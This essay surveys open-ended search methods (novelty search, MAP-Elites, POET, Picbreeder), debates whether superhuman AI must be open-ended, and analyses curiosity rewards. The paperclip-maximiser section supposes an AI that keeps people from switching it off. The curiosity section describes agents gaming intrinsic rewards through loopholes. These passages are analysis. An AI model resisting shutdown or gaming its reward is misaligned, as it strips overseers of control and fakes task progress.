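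Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, says that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations and that the grid grows quickly with the number of properties. Six properties with ten bands each make a million cells. To reduce the number of evaluations, Mouret uses the fact that the winners in different cells often have a lot in common. Combining what they share can produce good candidates faster.

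MAP-Elites uses an objective within each cell, and *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) relies on objectives even more. It splits a maze into regions and treats a robot's reward in each region as a separate objective. The program then selects robots by comparing them on one objective at a time, in random order, so a robot that excels in a single region can survive even if its total is low. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method beat MAP-Elites in the maze. This result suggests that much of the trouble with misleading objectives comes from adding everything up into one score. But somebody still had to divide the maze into regions, which is much like choosing the cells in MAP-Elites.

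### Changing the problem as well

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both work on a problem that stays the same. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, varies the problem too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried it on a simulated two-legged walker and obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then keeps doing three things:

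- It makes new courses by altering existing ones. It accepts only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers the most unusual.
- It trains each walker on its own course, with points for moving forward and a penalty of 100 for falling.
- It regularly tries out walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over the course.

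The exchanges can help in ways that nobody would plan. In one run, a walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch, since nothing there required it to stand up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and after several hundred rounds of training the copy learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further training. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

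Wang and colleagues compared POET with direct optimisation by taking five difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, and training new walkers on each from scratch with the same training method. Success required 230 points, but the best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The objective was misleading here too, because many of these walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, where standing still lost fewer points than falling.

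A tougher comparison gave the walker a series of courses, each slightly harder than the last, that led directly to the target course. This often worked for the easiest of the three difficulty classes but consistently fell short in the other two. Wang and colleagues also ran POET without exchanges between courses, and it solved no courses in the hardest class. The two versions differed in nothing else, so this is good evidence that the exchanges matter.

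The comparisons with direct training are less fair. They used only courses that POET had already solved, and nobody checked whether POET could solve courses that someone else had chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. They gave the graded series as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors. That budget left out POET's training on other courses, although it had up to twenty courses active at a time. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly seven years of work for a single core.

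POET explores when it chooses problems, but it trains each walker towards a fixed score. These two levels can work against each other, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimisation. Five settings, each with a maximum value, defined every course, so the original could combine obstacles in new ways but couldn't invent new kinds.

### Do the steps resemble the result?

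Stanley and Lehman argue that the intermediate discoveries that lead to a result, which they call stepping stones, rarely resemble it. This claim is broader than saying that some objectives mislead. If it is right, anyone who keeps only what looks like the goal will usually throw away what they need to reach it.

Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. The site showed a visitor a set of pictures, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site altered the networks behind them to make the next set. Visitors could publish their pictures. They could also continue evolving other people's, a feature that Secretan, Beato and colleagues emphasise in *Picbreeder*. Some visitors arrived with a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no target.

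Visitors started with random blobs and reached recognisable butterflies, apples and faces. The best-known picture, a skull, took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Someone trying to make a car would have discarded the frog because it doesn't look like one.

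Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this experimentally. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and ran the site's breeding program 20 times on each, replacing visitors' choices with a score for similarity to the target. Fourteen runs reproduced the simplest image, a random starting pattern, 11 reproduced a crescent and one reproduced an eye. That run took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 for the visitor who first found the eye. No run reproduced the butterfly, the skull or an abstract image called Warp, even after 30,000 generations.

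Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity than the one they used would make the problem worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that scores resemblance more accurately is more likely to reject them.

The experiment has a weakness, though, because visitors found the skull once, by chance, among thousands of other pictures. A fair comparison would ask a new group of visitors to find that same skull from scratch, which Woolley and Stanley concede is virtually impossible even for a person. Picbreeder therefore shows that exploring can reliably turn up something good when almost any good thing will do, but not that it is a better way to reach a chosen target. Woolley and Stanley accept this and argue that we should judge such searches by the range of their discoveries. That is reasonable for an art website, but it might not satisfy a company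 that needs a specific thing, such as a battery.

The visitors also contributed a great deal by recognising promising shapes and favouring symmetry, which later pictures could build on. Picking what people find interesting is much more selective than picking whatever is farthest from the archive. A later section looks at attempts to get that kind of judgement from language models.

A later result weakens the claim that the objective caused the failure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which Stanley and Lehman co-wrote, set the skull as a target for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every connection at once to reduce the error, whereas breeding tries random changes. Gradient descent reproduced the skull almost perfectly. Earle and colleagues similarly summarise the work on Picbreeder targets: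 breeding towards a single objective fails, adding quality diversity helps, and gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure works well.

An objective that traps one search may therefore not trap a stronger one. But gradient descent had the finished skull image to copy, so it could measure and correct its error at every point. Someone trying to invent a new kind of battery has no finished example to copy. The stepping-stone argument is much stronger for things nobody can yet describe in detail than for things somebody can specify completely.

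How a picture was found may also affect what you can do with it. When the runs that bred towards a target did reproduce the simplest image, their networks averaged about 23 connections, against 5 in the original. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changing one connection in a Picbreeder network tends to alter the whole picture in a meaningful way, and that gradient descent does not favour such networks. This could matter a lot to someone who wants to breed new pictures from the skull, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants the skull itself.

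### Which problems suit which search?

Optimising makes sense when small improvements reliably add up. Suppose each adjustment to an additive gives the battery company's cell a few more charge cycles, and nothing suggests a limit is near. The obvious method is then to keep the changes that raise the cycle count, and testing recipes just because they are unusual would waste the laboratory's time. Optimising also makes sense when someone can write an objective that takes the obstacles into account, such as distance along the corridors of a maze.

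Novelty search is worth trying when every attempt to improve the score stalls at about the same level. It also needs a sensible description of behaviour, an environment that limits the number of pointless variations, and fast tests. Slow tests often rule it out. The hard maze took about 35,000 tests on average, which a simple simulation can run quickly, but a laboratory testing 100 battery cells at a time, for a month each, would need about 29 years to run that many.

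MAP-Elites suits a company that wants many good options or expects its requirements to change, as long as a few properties capture the important differences between options. POET is worth the computation if the final task is too hard to learn directly and a computer can generate easier and stranger versions of it. Generating these versions is fairly simple for obstacle courses, but for electrolytes it would take a simulator accurate enough that a recipe that works in simulation also works in a real cell.

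Novelty search also combines well with an objective. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. They also report that when another researcher reran their maze experiments, novelty alone found the exit fastest, but combining novelty with closeness to the exit brought robots to it more precisely. A battery company might explore until it finds an electrolyte that works in a new way, then refine it to last more charge cycles.

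## Must a superhuman AI be open-ended?

Engineers can choose whether to use novelty search, MAP-Elites or POET for a given problem, but some researchers think an AI more capable than any human would need something like them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that such an AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Weinbaum and Veitas, and later Goertzel, go further and include self-transformation in their definition of intelligence. If these researchers are right, a machine that pursues one fixed goal for ever is a poor model of superhuman intelligence.

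### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start with a system that produces one artifact after another. An artifact can be a design, a proof, a trained agent or anything else. An observer studies the artifacts as they appear and tries to predict later ones. Let t be the number of artifacts the observer has studied, T the position in the sequence of the one to be predicted, and ℓ(t, T) the error of the prediction. E stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

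Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at some point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the observer would have predicted any of these later artifacts better if it had studied more of the earlier ones.

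Imagine a chemist who follows the recipes coming out of the electrolyte AI and tries to predict how many charge cycles each will last. With invented figures, the average errors might look like this:

| Recipes studied | Error on recipe 40 | Error on recipe 50 | Error on recipe 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 cycles | 350 | 420 |
| 20 | 220 | 280 | 330 |
| 30 | 150 | 190 | 260 |

The errors grow along each row and shrink down each column. If both patterns continued for ever, the AI would be open-ended for this chemist. The errors in a row don't have to grow at every step, but an error larger than all the earlier ones must always come eventually, even if the increases get smaller and smaller. The learnability condition is stricter, since every additional recipe has to improve the predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which further study only has to be unlikely to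 make the predictions worse.

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show that neither novelty nor learnability is enough for open-endedness on its own. The first television shows pure static, in which every dot is equally likely to be any shade. An observer who watches for a while learns these odds, and from then on no frame is harder to predict, on average, than any other. This television is learnable, but its novelty runs out. Somebody with a remote control keeps switching the second television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch surprises the observer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one, so this television isn't learnable.

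Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Suppose a system designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find every design new but could never grasp the principles behind them. Nor is it open-ended for a superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of flight, which can understand every design but finds none of them new.

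Observers also choose what to predict. A system might produce recipes whose charge cycles surprise the chemist but whose colours are easy to predict. Hughes and colleagues treat the choice of what to predict as the observer's view of what is interesting, so it depends on human judgement, as does the behaviour description in novelty search. However, they require the observer to fix the measure of error without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent more interesting ones and call the system open-ended because of those.

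### From superhuman to open-ended

The argument that a superhuman AI must have this property runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses them must be capable of it too.
3. Training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce this ability, because once an observer has learned the patterns in the data, the model has nothing new to show.
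4. Developers will therefore have to combine large models with methods that generate new experience, such as reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary search.

Hughes and colleagues accept that somebody could in principle collect all the data needed for a superhuman AI beforehand, since any such AI will have consumed some total quantity of data by the time it is built. But they think nobody could do so efficiently, because people seldom record how ideas and inventions develop. A battery paper, for example, reports the electrolyte that worked and leaves out most of the failures and changes of mind that led to it. Their model for a better approach is the scientific method, in which researchers make a guess, test it against evidence, write down what survived and use it for the next guess.

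The second step is the weakest. "A wide range of tasks" can be a finite list, so a machine could diagnose diseases, design bridges and write software better than anyone alive without producing surprises indefinitely. If the list includes scientific discovery, the machine will have to find things that people didn't foresee, but it won't have to keep finding them indefinitely.

Being superhuman doesn't make an AI's output learnable. A superhuman AI might produce a battery that works well but teaches chemists nothing, because nobody can understand why it works. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers, and say that researchers should build systems people can keep learning from. That is a sensible recommendation about which AIs to build, but it doesn't show that every superhuman AI must be open-ended. They also remark that a superhuman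 AI with a better memory than ours might still find its own output open-ended after people no longer did. So the claim that such an AI "must be open-ended" is incomplete without a specified observer.

### AlphaGo maximises wins

Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program from training. They were novel to expert players because they made moves that professionals were unlikely to make and still beat the best humans. They were also learnable, since people who studied the program's play improved their results against it. Training kept producing versions that could beat a human who had learned from the earlier ones.

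Whether the system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows the perfect strategy for Go and tries to predict how often each version of the system would win against that strategy. No version would be new to the oracle. The system would surprise an average club player earlier in its training than it would a professional, but the club player would eventually stop learning from it because its play would have become too strange to imitate.

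AlphaGo is a problem for this argument because it is about as clear a case of an optimiser as AI has produced. Its self-play training rewarded winning and gave no bonus for new moves. Orseau and colleagues used it as their example of a system best described by a goal. AlphaGo kept producing new play because it trained against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did and old tactics stopped working. A fixed objective can continue to require new behaviour if the environment keeps changing.

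Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what a system produces, whereas calling a system an "optimiser" or an "explorer" is a claim about which assumption best predicts its choices. An open-ended system can be either, so proving that superhuman AI must be open-ended would not show whether it has a fixed goal.

Whether AlphaGo keeps surprising an observer also depends on what the observer tries to predict. A spectator who predicts only the winner will soon be right nearly every time, but one who predicts the moves may be surprised for years. We should expect the same of any very capable optimiser in a rich environment, since it will keep reaching the same sort of outcome in ways that less capable observers don't foresee.

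Conversely, an explorer might constantly seek novelty without being open-ended. For example, it might mix chemicals in arbitrary new ways, so that its past mixtures give no clue to the next. It would then resemble the second television.

Their second example, AdA, is a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world has 25 billion possible task variants, and training prioritises those the agent can learn most from. Someone watching successive versions of AdA sees it master more and more kinds of task, in an order that makes sense. But the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA *finitely* open-ended. They think that with ten times as much computing it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. A larger agent with a richer set of tasks would stay open-ended for longer.

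They expect POET to run out of novelty as well, once its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings can describe. Go must also run out eventually, because it has a finite number of positions and therefore a best way to play. So all three of these artificial systems are open-ended only for a while. That may be enough in practice, since a system that surprised chemists for fifty years would be worth having. But it makes the contrast with an optimiser less sharp, because an optimiser for a difficult objective can also take a very long time to run out of improvements.

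An open-ended system can still leave parts of its subject unexplored. Such systems had produced novel and instructive play for years, but researchers looking for ways to beat rebuilt versions of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Does training on fixed data rule it out?

Hughes and colleagues give foundation models as an example of systems that are not open-ended. These are large models that developers train on huge, varied datasets and then adapt to many uses. Language models are the best-known kind. The argument is the same as for the first television. If the model could learn the patterns in its data, an observer could learn them too, and the model would then stop being novel.

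Hughes and colleagues concede that such a model can seem open-ended to a person. Someone who reads Wikipedia from easy articles to difficult ones keeps finding new surprises, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader reaches the limit of their memory. The reader then begins to forget what a derivative is, and the article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow. Hughes and colleagues think human technology avoids this problem because people compress what they know into a form that our collective memory can hold.

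This example shows that Hughes and colleagues use different observers to judge AlphaGo and foundation models. They call AlphaGo open-ended because human experts keep learning from it, although the oracle would not. They don't call foundation models open-ended, because they assume an observer who can model the entire training dataset, which no person comes close to being able to do. Neither system is open-ended to the near-perfect observer, while a language model may be open-ended to human experts in any field broad enough to exceed their memory. The remaining argument against foundation models is that they can produce only a limited amount of novelty, which is also true of AlphaGo, AdA and POET.

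They mention two further reasons why the argument doesn't apply to real models. Developers retrain the models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own conversations, so the data isn't really fixed. A model's output also depends on what a user gives it. With some outside test of which ideas are valid, a model could in principle keep recombining old ideas into new ones. In mathematics, one such test is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

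### Did progress level off?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues forecast that the gains foundation models get from more passively collected data alone would soon level off and would not be enough to produce superhuman AI. Mathematics is a good field in which to check this forecast, because computers can verify proofs and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems.

Overall progress did not stop. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's unreleased models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and that ten further results on other open problems followed. In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as the work of an internal frontier model.

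The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate was roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's commercial products. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that some prominent results did not follow the usual procedure, including one on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

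Nobody knows how many of the manuscripts are correct. OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told reporters that he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

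Even if we discount heavily for errors, this much mathematics suggests that the technology had not levelled off. But the forecast was about passive data *alone*, and by 2026 leading developers also used reinforcement learning and let models think for longer before answering. Two of the researchers behind OpenAI's entry in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, discussed both methods in an interview with Scientific American. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that an internal model had settled more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That doesn't tell us what the training consisted of.

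Hughes and colleagues list reinforcement learning as one of four ways to make foundation models open-ended, so if it produced the gains, they can claim the manuscripts as support. The breadth of that list also makes their forecast hard to refute, because almost anything developers have added to passive training since 2024 falls under one of the four headings. A proper test would compare two models with the same passive training, one of which also received reinforcement learning, on problems that neither had seen.

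The manuscripts count against one reading of the argument, that a model needs an elaborate search around it to produce many new results. Whatever happened in training, the model did so as one agent with one prompt, without a search that keeps an archive, generates new candidates from it and invents its own tasks.

### Are the manuscripts themselves open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition with a research laboratory whose artifacts are its papers. The observer is a research student at another laboratory, who finds later papers more and more surprising but understands each one better after reading the earlier ones. OpenAI's mathematical output fits this example closely.

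Many of the results seem to be novel. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model was choosing some of its own questions, as an explorer does. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this.

How much was new is also disputed. One of the ten earlier results concerned soficity, a problem in group theory. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argued in Scientific American that two recent papers by humans had already made crucial progress and that OpenAI had passed over them in its publicity, though he thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit them in the manuscript. A result may surprise a specialist much less than a newspaper reader, as we should expect if novelty depends on the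 observer.

Learnability seems less certain. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof wouldn't necessarily have helped him, since a computer can confirm that every step is valid without showing anyone why the theorem is true. But OpenAI says that its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science, which, if true, means that people have learned from at least that result.

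These reactions mostly concern single papers, but the definition is about sequences. To apply it, someone could give mathematicians 50 of the manuscripts to study, ask them to predict the methods used in the next 50, and compare their predictions with those of colleagues who had read only ten. Repeating this with later releases would show whether the methods continued to surprise them. The October release is one batch of answers, mostly to problems that OpenAI supplied, so by itself it can't show that a system keeps producing novel work.

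### Would a paperclip maximiser be intelligent?

Writers on AI risk often cite the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superhuman AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Goertzel argues in *Open-Ended Motivations* that such an AI would not be a general intelligence. He takes the underlying idea from Weinbaum, who also writes as Weaver.

In Goertzel's wording of that idea, an intelligent system maintains itself as a distinct individual and also transforms itself into something beyond what it is now, while coping with unpredictable situations and limited resources. The transformation can run through a series of systems, each creating the next with only a crude idea of what it will be like. The system picks up other goals, but these tend to serve self-maintenance and self-transformation. An observer can often say in hindsight what goal such a system was pursuing, but usually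 can't predict which goal it will seem to pursue after its next transformation.

Goertzel argues that a paperclip maximiser fails this test because reaching its goal would destroy it as an individual. It could maximise reward very well and still not be intelligent in his sense. He had already argued in his 2015 review that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistook the dangers of one way of building AI for dangers of AI in general, and that the dangers seem smaller if we think of intelligence as open-ended.

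The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here again means skill at prediction and planning. By learning more about the world, an agent can find out how to make paperclips and perhaps what people think of the project, but neither will change the goal of an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. Exceptions include very simple minds, which can't hold very complicated goals, and agents whose goal is to be stupid, which won't stay intelligent for long.

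The thesis is only that such combinations are possible, which is no reason to think that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser or that training tends to produce one. Goertzel is right to complain that people sometimes present a possible catastrophe as a likely one. But to argue that the danger is smaller, he has to show that a machine with superhuman planning skill can't have a fixed and foolish goal, or is unlikely to.

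His definition doesn't show this. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but says it would be better to think of it as a rogue physical process, comparable to an atom bomb. People already worry about atom bombs, and this machine, unlike a bomb, could plan. If we stopped calling it intelligent, it would be just as good at getting hold of metal and at keeping people from switching it off.

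The maximiser might not fail Goertzel's test until the very end. Until it ran out of raw material, it would have reason to keep itself running, and it might redesign itself many times to get better at making paperclips. It would maintain and transform itself in a complicated environment for perhaps millions of years. Goertzel tentatively proposes judging a series of systems by the complexity of the environment it deals with, and the maximiser could do well on that measure for almost all of its existence.

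In the same essay, Goertzel raises a more substantial objection to fixed goals, which is that a mind's concepts change as it grows, sometimes suddenly. Physicists who learned relativity, for example, replaced their old concept of time rather than just adding facts to it. A goal that depends on a concept may therefore change when the concept does, even if nobody decides to change the goal. An AI whose original goal was "paperclips" might discover that the word covers several different things at the atomic scale, and would then have to decide which of them to pursue.

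This is a reason to doubt that we can predict an AI's behaviour far into the future from its current goal, but it doesn't show that the goal will become more sensible. An agent that cares about its goal would have a reason to translate it carefully into its new concepts, just as an accountant converts a debt into a new currency without cancelling it.

### Could a creative mind keep a fixed goal?

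The physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) influenced Hughes and colleagues' account of science, rejects fixed goals for a different reason. He thinks people are special because they can create new explanations, and that this ability has no limits in principle. On his view, a mind with this ability can criticise any of its ideas, including its ideas about what to pursue, so a true artificial general intelligence could question any goal its makers gave it. If part of its program were shielded from criticism, there would be something it could not think about, so its intelligence would not be fully general.

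This challenges the paperclip maximiser more directly than Goertzel's definition does. To outwit all of humanity, the machine would have to invent things, understand people and recognise its own mistakes. It seems odd that a machine able to do all this would never question whether paperclips are worth having.

An agent might well question its goal and still keep pursuing it, because being able to revise a goal doesn't give it a motive to do so. A mother can imagine no longer caring about her children and can see that she would have more free time, but she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, because she cares about them now. Similarly, an agent that assesses its goal by asking what would lead to the most paperclips will conclude that it should keep the goal, even though it has thought freely and nothing was shielded from criticism.

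Deutsch's defenders can point out that people abandon even their deepest aims. Some priests lose their faith, and some revolutionaries come to hate the revolution. Such people usually have something else to judge the old aim by, such as honesty, affection, or horror at the results. A mind with many independent standards could revise any one of them in light of the others, which a mind with a single standard could not do. Deutsch's argument is therefore more persuasive for an AI that learns a mixture of values from human writing than for one with a single objective. Which of these an AI resembles depends on how its developers train it.

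An AI that revises its goals could revise them in any direction. If it started with the goal of curing diseases, it could reason its way to abandoning that goal too.

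## Is exploring only another way of optimising?

AlphaGo kept producing new play although its training rewarded only winning. If a fixed objective can lead to that much novelty, perhaps a system could also be given novelty as its fixed objective. An explorer would then be an optimiser that maximises surprise or knowledge instead of paperclips, and whatever holds for optimisers in general would hold for explorers too.

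### Curiosity as a score

Engineers often build curiosity in just this way. They give a reinforcement learning agent an intrinsic reward, which it earns for surprise, learning or information, independent of any outside task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward at each step as

r = r_task + η · r_intrinsic

where η is the weight of curiosity, which engineers can reduce as training goes on. Researchers have proposed several measures for the intrinsic part:

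| Measure | Reward for one step |
|---|---|
| Rarity | 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the agent has seen this observation before |
| Prediction error | −log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability that the agent had given to what it then observed |
| Information gain | Σ p(w) · log₂ [p(w)/q(w)], where q(w) and p(w) are the agent's probabilities for each possible world w before and after the observation |
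| Compression progress | C(old, h) − C(new, h), where C is the number of bits needed to store the history h with the agent's old or new compression program |

Suppose the electrolyte AI knows that one of four salts is corroding its test cells and thinks each equally likely. A test then identifies the salt. The AI had given that result a probability of 1/4, so it earns 2 bits for prediction error. It also earns 2 bits for information, because its probability for the corrosive salt rises from 1/4 to 1. Watching a coin toss would earn it 1 bit for prediction error every time but nothing for information, because the result doesn't depend on which salt is corrosive.

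In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recounts how his work moved through these measures. His first curious programs, from 1990, earned reward for prediction errors. He then rewarded improvements in prediction, because errors from pure noise never shrink, and later generalised this to improvements in compression. Newton's law of gravity is his example of a large reward, since one short formula lets a physicist store many observations of falling apples in far fewer bits. To measure the improvement, the old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history. Data becomes boring once the agent can find no shorter description of it.

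Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, went further and removed the outside task altogether. His agent has no teacher to hand out rewards, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. In the mathematics, it maximises

V = E[Σ γᵏ · u(hₖ)]

where hₖ is everything the agent has done and observed up to step k, u is the utility of that history, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which tries to collect as much reward as it can in an unknown computable environment, maximises the same expression with u equal to the latest reward. For a knowledge-seeking agent, u is information gain or surprise. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that the programs for the two kinds of agent differ only in their utility functions. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies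 Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) likewise compares a forager that maximises reward with one that maximises information, and calculates both strategies by reasoning backwards from the last step.

The knowledge-seeking agent's objective is also as fixed as a paperclip maximiser's. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes such agents as receiving their utility function "at birth" and maximising it from then on.

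### Scoring well without exploring

A measure of curiosity, like the count of charge cycles, can leave out what its designer cared about. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep watching a noisy television, because it can never predict the static. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports the same weakness in the version of Orseau's agent that seeks surprise.

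*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) introduces a machine for which rewarding rarity also fails. The machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in either case.

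Inspecting is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects misses nothing by leaving the display dark, because it can generate realistic readings from the known rule. An agent that plays can never tell whether the alarm will still ring, however long it has been silent. Yet every agent that maximises the discounted sum of its prediction errors plays, as does every agent that maximises rarity over a fixed run of 64 steps or more.

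Information gain passes this test as long as the agent discounts later rewards, and it also passes a test that some similar measures fail. Suppose the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One measure adds up the size of the change in each possible world's probability. Learning all four bits at once raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, which scores 1.875. Learning a single bit rules out half the remaining worlds and always scores 1, so learning three separately scores 3, and the agent prefers to know less. Information gain is 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second.

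*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an agent that maximises information gain does not mistake noise for information and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. But information gain does not measure whether the information is worth having. A printed book of a million random digits is not noise, because its contents stay the same and the agent can learn them. If the agent treats each possible text as a different world, it gains about 3.3 million bits from reading the book, but only 10 bits from finding out which of 1,024 additives stops batteries catching fire.

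In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks describes a stranger loophole in compression progress and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. The agent runs one on a million-bit seed that it hasn't looked at and records two million bits of output. It can find no pattern in the output, so it has to store every bit. Then it looks up the seed, replaces the recording with the seed and the program, and is rewarded for saving about a million bits. It can repeat this with longer seeds.

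The agent gains almost nothing from the trick if its measure of compression ignores computing time, because a program that tries every possible seed would already be a short description of the sequence. But Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power. Looks suggests giving more weight to compressing some kinds of data, such as faces or the knowledge in books. Someone then has to choose the weights, just as someone has to choose the behaviour description in novelty search.

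An agent that uses these loopholes is fully an optimiser, because asking what would raise its score is the best way to predict what it will do. Anyone who expected it to seek whatever is new or learnable would have predicted that it would inspect the alarm. Curiosity is therefore easy to write as an objective, but an agent that maximises that objective may not be much of an explorer.

### An optimiser that experiments

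An optimiser with no intrinsic reward will also explore if it expects to profit from it. Suppose the battery company's usual recipe earns 0.6 units of money per batch. An untested recipe earns a fixed amount per batch, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and making one batch will reveal that amount.

The new recipe earns 0.5 on average, so testing it costs 0.1 in expectation. There is a 40% chance that it beats the old one, and if it does, it earns 0.2 more on average. The test is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for every later batch. With n batches still to come after the test, the expected net gain is

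0.08n − 0.1

With one later batch this is −0.02, and with two it is +0.06. So an optimiser tests the new recipe if it will make at least two batches afterwards. After the test, it uses whichever recipe earned more and stops experimenting, because it has nothing left to learn about either.

Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming the calculation. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents purely to maximise reward in simple gambling games and grid worlds, and found that the agents sought information when past experience helped predict the future and they could remember it. The paper's hypothesis adds a third condition, that training must credit early actions for rewards that come much later. All three conditions hold in the recipe example because the new recipe keeps earning the same amount, the company remembers the result, and the later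 batches count. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) also gets exploration from reward alone, using an objective that allows for repeated attempts under uncertainty.

Schmidhuber accepts that a sufficiently general reward maximiser would discover when curiosity helps. He would build curiosity in anyway, because discovering its value could take an enormous amount of computing, especially when outside rewards are rare. Built-in curiosity is a shortcut to what a better optimiser would have worked out, but it may persist when it no longer increases reward. A curious AI might test the new recipe on the company's last batch, which an AI that maximises earnings would never do.

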